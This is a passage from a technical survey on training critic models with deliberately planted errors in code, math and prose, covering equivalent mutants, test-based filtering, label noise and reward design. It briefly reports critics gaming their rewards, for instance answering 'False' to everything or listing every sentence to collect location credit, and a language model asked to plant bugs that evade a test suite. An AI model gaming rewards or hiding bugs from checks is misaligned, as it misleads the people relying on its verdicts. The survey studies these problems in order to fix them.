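The gains for the two weaker models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-VL-7B rose from 35.3% to 53.1% on MathVista, but the model behind the critic scored 61.4% on its own, so the critic may have been supplying answers as well as finding errors. In one published example, the critic's feedback states that the capital of Oregon is Salem. The team measured only the accuracy of the revised answers, not how many natural errors the critic found or how many false ones it reported.

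### Altered sentences in summaries and longer text

Researchers planted errors in prose well before language models could do it on request. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) introduced FactCC, a critic that judges whether one sentence of a summary agrees with the source document. To make training data, a program picks random sentences from news articles and uses them as correct examples, since each agrees with the article it came from. It makes further correct examples by paraphrasing these sentences, for instance by translating them into another language and back.

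The program then plants errors by rule. Given the sentence "Ortiz sold 40 of her paintings in Madrid" from the article, it can negate the verb, change "her" to "his", or replace "40" or "Madrid" with another number or place from the same article. Because the replacement comes from the article, the critic can't spot the error merely by looking for names that don't appear there. The program doesn't check the result, though, so if Ortiz also sold 40 of her paintings in Lisbon, replacing "Madrid" with "Lisbon" would produce a true sentence labeled "wrong".

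FactCC reached a weighted accuracy of 72.88% on model-written summaries, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). This was a good result for such crude edits, about 20 points better than a similar model trained on general examples of whether one sentence follows from another. But FactCC failed on summaries that reworded the source heavily. Its training sentences were all copies or paraphrases of single sentences, so it had little training on claims that condense a whole paragraph. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) objects more broadly that rules can't imitate every kind of factual error, which limits how good critics trained this way can get.

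FAVA uses a language model to insert the errors instead. The system, described in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), first retrieves documents relevant to a passage. A second model then marks each factual error, names its type and, where possible, corrects it. Prompting ChatGPT to do this proved difficult, so the developers trained a smaller model on passages with inserted errors. FAVA detected errors better than ChatGPT and GPT-4 on real model outputs that people had annotated. That comparison tests the whole system, including retrieval, so the gain can't be attributed to the inserted errors alone.

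The injector's mistakes remain a problem in prose, which can't be checked by running a program. *FRED* (2025), which applies a similar method to financial text, calls systematic mistakes during insertion "inevitable". Its developers chose the three injector models that produced the fewest unfixable errors, and used all three to keep the critic from learning patterns specific to one model. They also drew error types at random, so that the critic wouldn't see mostly one type, and planted more errors in longer passages, so that long texts wouldn't be unusually clean.

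## Checking that a planted error is real and correctly labelled

An injector's record reliably shows what changed, but the critic's training labels are correct only if the changed part is wrong and the rest is right. This condition can fail in five ways.

| Failure | Example | What the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| The change is harmless | The injector turns `max(seats - taken, 0)` into `max(0, seats - taken)` | To reject correct code |
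| The error isn't where the record puts it | A model asked to corrupt step 4 leaves it valid, but drops a minus sign while rewording step 2 | To reject a valid step and accept a wrong one |
| The change causes further errors | A function now returns feet instead of metres, so calculations elsewhere go wrong too | To accept those calculations, if the record lists only the function |
| The original was already wrong | `can_book` ignores a rule about wheelchair seats, and the injector changes `<=` to `<` | To overlook the missing rule |
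| The text gives the error away | A comment next to the bug announces it | To look for the comment |

### Equivalent mutants

In code, most harmless changes are equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. BugLab's detector learned to report some of these as bugs. In Python, `x.find(y)` returns the position of `y` in `x`, or −1 if `y` isn't there. It never returns less than −1, so `x.find(y) <= -1` and `x.find(y) == -1` always give the same result. But the detector often flagged the first and suggested the second as a repair. Allamanis and colleagues attribute this to the selector, which treated such changes as bugs when it planted them. The detector also proposed swapping variables that referred to the same object in memory.

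In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) examined 1,992 Java mutants by hand to find out why some are equivalent. They found 215 equivalent mutants. About two-thirds of these, like the `find` example, never changed the program's state. Another 31% changed something that didn't affect the output, such as a starting value that the program overwrites before reading. The rest were in code that never runs.

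No procedure can correctly identify every equivalent mutant. For any program Q, we can write a function that runs Q and then returns 0, and a mutant that returns 1 instead. The two are equivalent only if Q never finishes, because otherwise they return different values. A procedure that always recognised equivalence could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. But the proof doesn't rule out a tool that recognises many common cases.

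Measured rates of equivalent mutants vary widely. Kushigian and colleagues estimate that 1.8% to 5.2% of all mutants are equivalent in the seven projects they studied, with a median of 3.0%. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) reports 1.1% for rule-based tools and 4.7% for language models. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites rates from 4% to 39%.

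Some of the variation comes from the choice of operators. For example, an operator that replaces a number with its absolute value does nothing if the number is never negative. Some also comes from which mutants a study counts. Kushigian and colleagues point out that if 5% of mutants are equivalent and the tests catch 80% of all mutants, then 25% of the remaining mutants are equivalent.

This helps explain why the rate of equivalent mutants was much higher at Meta, which built a system called ACH to plant privacy bugs that its existing tests would miss. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, checked 381 of ACH's mutants by hand and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent. In most of these, the model had only added a comment.

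*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats equivalent mutants as negligible and doesn't check for them. This seems reasonable when only 1% or 2% of mutants are equivalent, but it would be a serious mistake with mutants like Meta's.

### Running tests before and after

The usual check for code is to keep a mutant only if a test that passed on the original now fails. If the test gives consistent results, a failure proves that the change affects behaviour. The original may still contain bugs that the tests miss. A mutant that passes the tests may also contain a real bug because, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes, tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

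The filter therefore removes subtle bugs along with harmless changes. If a bug shows up on a share $q$ of inputs, and the suite has $n$ tests with randomly chosen inputs, the chance that at least one test catches it is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With ten tests, a bug that affects half of all inputs has a 99.9% chance of entering the training set, while one that affects 1% of inputs has a 9.6% chance. The critic is therefore trained mostly on the kind of bug that ordinary testing already finds.

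*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) measured how many real bugs small test suites miss. It used two sets of short Python problems, each with a small suite (three to eight tests per problem on average) and a much larger one. Among mutants made by mutmut, a rule-based tool, the small suites caught 2,992 and missed 697. The larger suites caught 321 of those 697, so at least 46% of the mutants that a filter using the small suites would have discarded as harmless were real bugs.

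The loss is far greater when the injector is good at planting subtle bugs. Kiele and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to plant one bug in each of 164 problems, first without showing the model the small test suite and then with instructions to evade that suite.

| Outcome | Tests hidden from the model | Tests shown to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the small suite | 143 | 4 |
| Caught only by the larger suite | 20 | 144 |
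| Missed by both suites | 1 | 9 |
| Failed to run or timed out | 0 | 7 |

Filtering with the small suite would keep 143 bugs from the first set but only 4 from the second, although the second set contains far more of the bugs that a critic most needs to learn.

Passing even the larger suite was weak evidence that a change was harmless. Across both problem sets, 65 of the bugs designed to evade the tests passed both suites. One researcher read all 65 and judged that 49 were real bugs and 9 were equivalent to the original code. The other 7 changed behaviour that the task left open, such as which value to keep when merging dictionaries that share a key, so nobody could say that the new behaviour was wrong.

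Mature projects have the same problem. In Kushigian and colleagues' sample, the projects' tests ran the code containing 1,289 mutants but did not catch them. Only 192 (15%) were equivalent.

Szalontai and colleagues also used test results to decide when to stop training their bug-writing model. They stopped as soon as more of its altered programs passed all their tests than before. This is a sensible way to avoid harmless edits, but it also favours a model that plants obvious bugs.

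Developers can recover some subtle bugs by writing a new test for each mutant that passes the existing tests. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025), a language model has up to ten attempts to write a test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Such a test proves that the two programs differ, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are equivalent. ACH also relies on such tests, and produced 571 of them from 4,660 mutants that it had classified as real bugs.

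### Proving that a change does nothing

Comparing compiled code can show that some changes are harmless. If a compiler turns the original program and the mutant into identical instructions, they must behave in the same way, but programs whose instructions differ may still be equivalent.

This check is rarely wrong, but it misses many equivalent mutants. Of Kushigian and colleagues' 215 equivalent mutants, it found 7 (about 3%) with Java's standard compiler and 11 (about 5%) with an additional optimisation tool. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) cites a figure of 30% from earlier work. The result depends on the mutation operators and on how much the compiler simplifies the code.

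Kushigian and colleagues did better with ten rules for common patterns, which found 63 of the 215 (29%). One rule discards certain changes to comparisons between −1 and the result of `indexOf`, Java's counterpart to `find`. Another recognises a starting value that is never read. The rules take about half a second per equivalent mutant found, compared with well over an hour for compiling every mutant. Kushigian and colleagues wrote the rules after studying these mutants, so 29% may slightly overstate how well the rules work, though they also worked well on twelve other projects.

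For formal reasoning, a solver can test whether a planted conclusion follows from the earlier steps, as Chi and Wang do. Someone must first translate ordinary prose into logic, and the translation may be wrong.

### Comparing final answers and counting changed steps

Written mathematics usually has no tests, so some developers keep a corrupted solution only if its final answer is wrong. But a solution can reach the right answer even if a particular step is wrong, and a wrong answer can come from an error in a different step.

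In the earlier example, Ann has $75, spends $35 on shorts and $20 on shoes, and buys four tops with the rest. The correct price is $5 per top. If an injector changes step 3 to 35 + 20 = 65, and the model writing the remaining steps then miscalculates 75 − 65 as 20, the final answer is still $5, so the filter discards a solution with a real planted error.

Suppose the injector replaces step 3 with "75 − 35 = 40 is left after the shorts". This is a valid step towards the answer, but the continuation miscalculates 40 − 20 as 30 and gets a price of $7.50 for the tops. The filter keeps the solution, and the record labels step 3 as the error, although the error is in step 4. Replayed agent runs can be mislabelled in the same way.

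Filtering by final answer also removes solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, so the critic may learn to accept any step that leads to a correct answer. The ProcessBench annotators found that such solutions are common on hard problems.

In StructReward, Li and colleagues confirm that only one step changed. This check would catch the model in the table above that altered step 2 when asked to corrupt step 4. A diff does the same for code, but neither check shows that the new step is wrong.

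### Asking a model to judge

Many planted errors cannot be checked with a test or a solver, so developers ask a language model whether the change matters. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from code.

Foster and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B the original and mutated versions of a class and asked whether they would always behave the same way. When they counted "unsure" as "equivalent", 79% of the mutants that the model labelled equivalent really were, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. If a developer had used the model to filter a training set, about a quarter of the remaining "bugs" would still have been harmless.

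Precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96 when a program first removed the injector's comments and counted a mutant as equivalent if its code then matched the original. Foster and colleagues don't credit the judge for this increase, because the plain text comparison had found many of the equivalent mutants and most of the others were easy. The person who checked the 381 mutants had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of them.

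Shu and colleagues tested judges on a harder set of 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs in C from a collection called MutantBench. They calculated F1 separately for equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, then averaged the two. The last row of the table shows what a judge would score by calling every pair non-equivalent.

| Judge | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 53.6% | 19.4% |
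| GPT-4, prompted with three examples | 55.9% | 24.4% |
| UniXCoder, a small model trained for the task | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| CodeT5+, trained for the task | 85.6% | 91.6% |
| "Different" every time | 45.9% | 14.3% |

GPT-4 was only slightly better than a judge that never looked at the code. The trained models did far better, but Shu and colleagues split the pairs at random, so the models had probably seen other mutants of the same programs during training and may do worse on unfamiliar projects. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. In *Equivalent Mutants Analysed via Deductive Verification*, Demeyer (2025) notes that the labels in MutantBench come from earlier papers, and calls the mutants "supposedly" equivalent.

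These results are weak evidence about current models, since the GPT-4 version dates from 2023. *STMutants* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, on programs that control industrial machines. The models had to predict whether a test would expose a mutant. They made no mistakes on some kinds of mutant, but were unreliable when the mutant's effect appeared only after several cycles or depended on stored values. Running the test would have given the answer in each case, so a model's judgement is most useful for errors that can't be checked by running code.

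People also make mistakes when judging whether mutants are equivalent. *Cerebro* (2021) cites an error rate of about 20%. The work is slow, too. Kushigian and colleagues spent over 160 hours on their 1,992 mutants, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) cites a study that took six person-months to classify 1,230.

### Wording that gives the error away

A planted error can be real and correctly located and still teach the critic nothing useful. DebugBench is a set of 4,253 buggy programs that GPT-4 made from correct answers to programming problems. Szalontai and colleagues found programs in it with the comment "Here is the bug", a variable called `unclosedString` whose value begins with the word "bug", and an expression containing the tag `<bug>`. A critic could detect these errors by searching for the word "bug".

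Broken syntax also gives away planted errors. Python can't parse 832 of DebugBench's 1,414 Python programs, so a critic trained on them could do well by only checking syntax. Checking that each program fails a test wouldn't remove these, because code that doesn't parse fails every test.

Developers can delete comments and discard code that doesn't parse, but giveaways in prose are harder to remove. Chi and Wang use a language model to translate their logical chains into English, and they tell it which steps are wrong and why so that it can describe the reasoning accurately. This makes the model likely to hint at the error, so their prompt bans a list of words from the text that the critic sees. Some are obvious, such as "mistake", "wrong" and "invalid". Others are ordinary words that would reveal particular kinds of error. For example, the model might write that a step skipping a prerequisite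 "assumes" something, or that a redundant step "repeats" an earlier one.

A word list can't cover every hint. It should also apply to the correct chains, since otherwise the absence of the listed words could become a clue.

### A worked example of label noise

Suppose a developer plants 1,000 errors, 80 of which are harmless, and trains a critic on the altered programs and the 1,000 originals. The 80 harmless changes are labelled "wrong".

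The harm grows as the critic improves. If the critic already gives a 99% probability to the true verdict on every program, it rates each harmless change as only 1% likely to be a bug. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the critic gives to the recorded label.

| Training examples | Number | Loss on each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Real bugs | 920 | 0.01 | 9 |
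| Harmless changes labelled "wrong" | 80 | 4.61 | 368 |

The harmless changes are 4% of the examples but account for 95% of the loss, so further training mostly pushes the critic to call them bugs. It may memorise them, or it may learn what they have in common and then raise false alarms on ordinary code, as BugLab's detector did with `<= -1`. A method that selects high-loss bugs makes this worse, because a good detector's loss is highest on the harmless changes.

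Label noise also distorts the test results if the test set comes from the same injector. Suppose the test set also has 1,000 recorded errors, 80 of them harmless. Critic A finds more of the real bugs, but critic B has learned to recognise the injector's harmless edits and gets credit for flagging them.

| Critic | Real bugs flagged | Harmless changes flagged | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
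| Perfect | 920 of 920 | 0 of 80 | 100% | 92.0% |
| A | 828 of 920 | 4 of 80 | 90.0% | 83.2% |
| B | 782 of 920 | 76 of 80 | 85.0% | 85.8% |

A perfect critic's measured recall is only 92%, and B appears better than A even though it finds fewer real bugs and raises more false alarms.

Running tests would remove all 80 harmless changes, but it would also discard the real bugs that the tests miss. If the tests catch 80% of the real bugs, 736 remain and 184 are discarded. Labelling everything that passes the tests as correct would be worse than having no filter, since it would replace 80 false labels with 184. The filter also inflates critic A's measured recall. If A finds 95% of the bugs that the tests catch and 70% of those they miss, its true recall is still 90%, but its measured recall on the filtered set is 95%.

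## Turning a corrupted solution into a training signal

An injector's record contains the error's location, type and correction. Developers can use this information to label each step, write a critique for the critic to imitate, or score the critic's own critiques.

### Labels for step scores

Most step-scoring critics are language models with a new final layer. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes the usual design, in which this layer outputs the probability that a step is correct instead of predicting the next word. Training uses the output only at the end of each step.

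For a solution with $T$ steps, scores $r_t$ and labels $y_t$, the loss is the cross-entropy from the first section with a factor $m_t$ added:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right],$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the step counts and 0 if training ignores it. Some implementations, such as the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divide the sum by the number of steps that count. If the injector planted the error in step $\ell$, the earlier steps get the label 1 and step $\ell$ gets 0. Developers usually ignore every step after that. In an unaltered solution, all steps count and all have the label 1.

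The coupon problem from the first section shows why developers drop the later steps. In this version, the injector puts an error in line 2 and carries it forward. The critic's scores are made up for illustration.

| Line | Critic's score | Loss if labelled correct | Loss if labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 14 × 3 = 42 | 0.95 | **0.05** | |
| 2. 42 − 5 = 38 | 0.6 | | **0.92** |
| 3. 50 − 38 = 12 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
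| 4. Answer: 12 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Only the bold figures count toward the loss, which is 0.97. Labelling lines 3 and 4 "wrong", even though they follow from line 2, would raise the loss to 3.78, with about three-quarters of it coming from those two lines. Training would then mostly teach the critic to reject valid steps instead of catching the mistaken subtraction in line 2.

Dropping the later steps is also equivalent to training the critic to predict the position of the first error. If $r_t$ is the critic's probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, the probability it assigns to the first error being in line 2 is 0.95 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.38. Its negative logarithm is 0.97, the same loss as before. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* states the training objective in this form, with position $T+1$ meaning "no error".

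*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels the solution up to each step by whether it contains any error. Lines 3 and 4 then have a clear label, since the solution has already gone wrong. But a low score on line 4 no longer means that line 4 introduced the error, so only the first low score shows where it is.

### The injector's description as target text

A critic that writes feedback can learn by imitating finished critiques. Training raises the probability of each word in the target critique, given the solution and the words before it. For the coupon problem, the target might be "Line 2 is wrong: 42 − 5 is 37, not 38." A program can fill in this sentence from the record of the injected error, as REFINER's did, or the model that inserts the error can explain it at the same time.

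Because the record includes the repair, the target critique can state the correction as well as the fault. Critiques written by people often leave out the correction. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* that nearly half of the critiques in an OpenAI dataset, and 90% of those in a dataset about videos, don't give enough information to fix the problem.

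However, knowing the bug doesn't guarantee the best critique. McAleese and colleagues report that the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT sometimes found a model's critique more helpful than their own, even though they tended to overrate their own explanations.

Imitation also gives no special weight to the words that matter most. Writing "line 3" instead of "line 2" changes a single word and makes the critique wrong, while a good paraphrase may share few words with the target.

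### Scoring critiques against the record

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques and the record serves only to score them, so the wording can vary. A simple reward is

$$R = H - \lambda F,$$

where $H$ is the number of planted errors that the critique identifies, $F$ is the number of complaints that match no planted error, and $\lambda$ is the charge for each of those.

Suppose a complaint has probability $p$ of matching a planted error that the critique hasn't already named. Including it changes the expected reward by $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The table shows the best policy for a critic with four possible complaints, each about a different line, whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

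| Charge $\lambda$ | Minimum probability | Complaints to make | Expected errors found | Expected false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All four | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | None | 0 | 0 |

The critic does best by complaining about everything if false complaints carry no penalty, but a penalty of 10 makes reporting nothing the best choice even when it is 90% sure of an error. As with Critic-V's score, complaints about real errors that were already in the solution before the injection also count as false.

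Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, trained a critic with a reward that has no such charge. They planted errors in answers based on Wikipedia articles, for example by changing "red rose" to "pink rose", and had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B return a verdict, a list of false passages and a corrected answer. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{location}}.$$

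The location term adds up how closely each listed passage matches a recorded false sentence, then divides the total by the number of recorded sentences. The critic could therefore get full marks for location on a flawed answer by listing every sentence. It could exceed full marks by listing the same false sentence twice with slightly different endings. A wrong verdict on a clean answer does lower the score by 0.5, which discourages some false alarms.

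The critic's verdicts don't seem to have become less accurate. Their average F1 across seven test sets rose from 76.7 to 79.7, and both precision and recall improved. The evidence on locations is weaker. The critic scored 58.7 for location on 285 flawed summaries, about the same as GPT-4.1's 59.1. Liu and colleagues describe that measure as analogous to the location reward, so it may also fail to account for extra sentences.

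Any such reward requires a way to decide whether a complaint matches the record. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a stricter measure for evaluation. GPT-5.5 splits a critique into claims and matches each to at most one point in a reference list made from human feedback. The score is $2M/(a+h)$, where $a$ is the number of claims, $h$ is the number of reference points and $M$ is the total strength of the matches. Repeating a claim lowers the score because it increases $a$ but not $M$. For example, a critique with five claims, two of which perfectly match points in a list of three, scores 4/8, or 0.5.

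A critique can also locate the error and still be wrong about it. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests how well models judge research designs with planted flaws, counts an exact match only if the critique identifies the altered element, what it was changed to and why that causes a problem. Its grader rejects a critique whose suggested fix would recreate the flaw. In the coupon problem, this rule would reject a critique that says line 2 should be 38.

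Some rewards don't use a record of the error. *SWE-Critix* (2026) gives a critic of coding agents +1 if its verdict agrees with the test results and −1 otherwise, so a correct verdict with an invented reason still gets +1. *ReCrit* (2026) bases its reward on how criticism changes the answer, with the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one and the largest penalty for the reverse.

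Developers can also adjust the balance between missed errors and false complaints after training. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT made fewer false complaints but missed more bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore compared 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total when they added a bonus for each passage it commented on to its reward-model score. A larger bonus has much the same effect as a smaller $\lambda$. The researchers didn't know which balance would be most useful to the people reviewing the code.

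### Pairs of better and worse critiques

Preference training needs only a judgement of which of two critiques is better. Both should concern the same corrupted answer, so that the only difference is in the critiques. In Critic-V, Zhang and colleagues paired critiques that had scored well against the planted errors with lower-scoring ones. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

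$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(c_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(c_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(c_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(c_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c_w$ the better critique and $c_l$ the worse one. $\pi$ gives the critic's probabilities, $\pi_0$ those of a copy frozen before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the critic may move from the copy. The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, and falls as the better critique becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

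Two sampled critiques may also differ in length and style, and the critic could learn to prefer those instead. Developers can get a closer match by planting an error in a correct critique. Cen and colleagues had language models make four kinds of change, shown here for the coupon problem:

| Change to the critique | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Line 2 should be 37, not 38. |
| Replace a point | Line 2 should be 36, not 38. |
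| Insert a point | Line 2 should be 37, not 38. Line 1 should be 45, not 42. |
| Delete a point | The solution is correct. |
| Remove the correction | Line 2 should not be 38. |

Insertion usually makes the worse critique the longer one, and deletion often makes it the shorter one, so mixing the two would keep the critic from judging by length alone.

Cen and colleagues trained models on the damaged critiques as if they were correct, rather than using them as the worse half of a pair, to measure how much critique quality matters. For the original data, trained experts criticised model-written video captions until a model could revise them accurately. The table shows how well the trained models wrote captions, chose the better of two captions, and wrote critiques. Captions and critiques are scored by word overlap with a reference.

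| Critiques used in training | Captions | Choosing the better caption | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and checked | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Correction removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Point deleted | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Point inserted or replaced | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

False points did the most damage, causing a fall from 89.8% to 47.1%. That fall is surprisingly large because the labels for that task depend only on which caption is better. Some of the "false" points may happen to be true, since the models that inserted them were given the caption and the critique but not the video.

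### Clean examples

A critic trained only on flawed solutions can learn to report an error every time. With step scores, the problem is worst in the last steps. Suppose every solution has four steps, the injector corrupts one at random, and training ignores the steps after it. Training then uses the fourth step only when it contains the error, so the critic never gets an example of a fourth step labeled correct.

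| Step | Labelled "wrong", flawed solutions only | Labelled "wrong", with as many clean solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% |

In the flawed solutions, step 4 counts in training only when it contains the error, so its label is always "wrong" and the critic can label it without reading it. Clean solutions provide examples of correct final steps. Critics that write feedback also need clean examples, with a suitable target text. Cen and colleagues use a fixed sentence stating that the caption is accurate and needs no edits.

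Published recipes use different ratios of flawed to clean examples. Liu and colleagues trained on 5,999 flawed and 12,454 clean ones, about one to two. The neuro-symbolic PRM trained on equal numbers of planted errors and correct steps, while most of CriticGPT's data contained planted bugs. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, first tried reinforcement learning on data that was about 75% flawed. The critic soon tended to answer "False" to everything, which earned the reward about three times out of four. Sampling flawed and correct solutions one to one solved the problem. None of these mixtures is close to ordinary code, where bugs are much rarer.

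Critics can also drift towards reporting no errors if the reward is easier to earn on clean text. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained critics on model-written text in which people had marked the unsupported passages. On flawed text, the reward was the F1 score between a critic's list of passages and the marked ones. On clean text, an empty list earned the full reward of 1. As training went on, the critics reported fewer errors, so precision stayed high while recall fell.

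Su and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same input, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. They halved the resulting values for clean examples. Lowering the rewards themselves wouldn't have helped, because rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 both become 1, 1, −1 and −1. For a 7-billion-parameter critic, the change raised recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%.

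Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, saw the same drift in a 4-billion-parameter critic. Moving from supervised training to GRPO raised precision from 57.5% to 66.4% but cut recall from 59.9% to 55.1%. Halving the values for clean examples brought recall back to 58.7%, but F1 barely changed, from 60.2 to 60.4. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) added a bonus to the reward for catching wrong sentences and a penalty for missing them. F1 on wrong sentences rose during training with this addition and fell without it.

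### Critiques of a solver's own errors

*Critique to Verify* uses solutions that a mathematical solver wrote during its own training, rather than solutions with planted errors. Yang and colleagues gave each one to a small language model, along with the question and a reference solution. The model had to analyse the solver's solution step by step without mentioning the reference, then end with "True" or "False". They kept the critique if this verdict matched whether the solver's final answer was right. They then trained a critic to write such critiques without the reference, and improved it by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts.

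The errors are natural, so the critic trains on the kind of mistake it will later judge. But there is no record of where each error is, and the filter checks only the verdict. When the team checked 30 critiques from each of two datasets by hand, 80% were accurate in one and 77% in the other.

The example in the paper contains a mistake. The problem asks how many games 16 teams must play so that any three teams include two that have met. The solver answers 65, and the critique correctly gives 56, but the critique's first step applies the condition to pairs of teams that haven't met instead of pairs that have.

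To choose among 16 solutions to a problem, the critic writes 16 critiques of each, and the share with the verdict "True" helps determine how much that solution's vote counts. This raised accuracy from 55.7% with plain voting to 58.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, and from 61.8% to 63.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Critics trained only to imitate critiques reached 55.5% and 62.2%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on verdicts.

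The written critiques were still necessary, because the untrained model almost never produced a usable critique and sometimes repeated its instructions instead. They were evidently good enough to start from, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether more accurate explanations, such as those an injector's record can provide, would have produced a better critic.

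## How detectors trained on seeded code bugs do on real bugs

Detectors trained on seeded bugs do badly in real projects for two separate reasons. Real bugs are harder for them to find than seeded ones, and nearly all real code is correct. He and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They trained CuBERT to detect variable misuse, using equal numbers of clean functions and functions with a randomly seeded bug, and ran it on three test sets:

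1. The first had 336 clean functions and 336 with a seeded bug. The detector was close to perfect.
2. The second had 336 real bugs instead of the seeded ones. Recall fell by 56 percentage points and precision by 7.
3. The third had the same real bugs among 61,539 clean functions. Precision fell to about 3%.

The real bugs and the clean functions came from the same public Python projects. To find the bugs, He and colleagues searched the projects' histories for changes that undid one of BugLab's rewrite rules. A graph neural network did similarly badly whether it had trained on random bugs or on BugLab's.

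### From 87% precision to 3%

On the third test set, the detector trained on seeded bugs had a recall of 35.42% and a precision of 3.43%. It therefore flagged about 119 of the 336 buggy functions and gave about 3,470 warnings in total, of which about 3,350 were false. That is a false positive rate of 3,350/61,539, or 5.4%.

A rate of 5.4% looks harmless in a balanced test. If $R$ is the recall, $F$ the false positive rate and $n$ the number of clean functions for each buggy one, then

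$$\text{precision} = \frac{R}{R + nF}.$$

| Clean functions per buggy one | Precision at the same $R$ and $F$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (a balanced test) | 87% |
| 183 (the third test set) | 3.4% |
| 2,000 (an estimate that He and colleagues cite for real code) | 0.3% |

The detector would have to flag only 0.19% of clean functions, about 28 times fewer than it did, for half of its warnings on the third set to be right.

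### Seeded bugs first, then real ones

He and colleagues address this problem by training in two phases. For variable misuse, the first phase used 147,409 seeded bugs and as many clean functions. The second used only 626 real bugs among 118,888 clean functions, close to the ratio in the third test set.

They also added a contrastive term to the loss in the first phase. A function and its buggy copy differ in only a token or two, so the network tends to represent them by similar vectors, $h$ and $h'$. The added term is proportional to $\cos(h, h')$, so minimising the loss pushes the two vectors apart.

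A second change, the focal loss, deals with the large number of clean functions. If $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to the right verdict, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^2 \log p$$

instead of $-\log p$. Suppose the detector is 99% sure of the right verdict on each of 190 clean functions, but gives the right verdict on one buggy function a probability of only 0.1.

| Loss | 190 clean functions together | One buggy function |
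|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.91 | 2.30 |
| Focal | 0.0002 | 1.87 |

Nearly half of the ordinary loss comes from functions that the detector already judges correctly, whereas almost all of the focal loss comes from the missed bug.

The table compares this method with four simpler ways of training on variable misuse. The counts of warnings follow from the reported percentages.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Correct warnings | False warnings |
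|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded bugs only | 3.43% | 35.42% | 119 | about 3,350 |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Seeded and real bugs mixed | 5.66% | 24.11% | 81 | about 1,350 |
| Two phases, both with seeded bugs | 35.59% | 6.25% | 21 | 38 |
| Seeded bugs, then real bugs | 64.79% | 13.69% | 46 | 25 |

When trained only on real bugs, the detector classified every function as bug-free. Training on a mix of real and seeded bugs helped little, probably because the seeded bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to one.

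The version trained on seeded bugs in both phases had the same proportion of clean code in its second phase as the full method. It gave very few false warnings, so most of the reduction in false warnings came from training on realistic amounts of clean code. Replacing the seeded bugs in the second phase with real ones more than doubled the number of bugs found.

The full method still missed 86% of the bugs, and it found fewer than the detector trained only on seeded ones. Its average precision, which covers all confidence thresholds, was three to four times higher than that of seeded or mixed training. The gain therefore can't be explained by a higher threshold alone, which would also have reduced the seeded-only detector's false warnings. Clean code helped here too. Average precision was 21.0 when the second phase used the natural ratio of buggy to clean functions, but 7.4 when He and colleagues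 used equal numbers of each.

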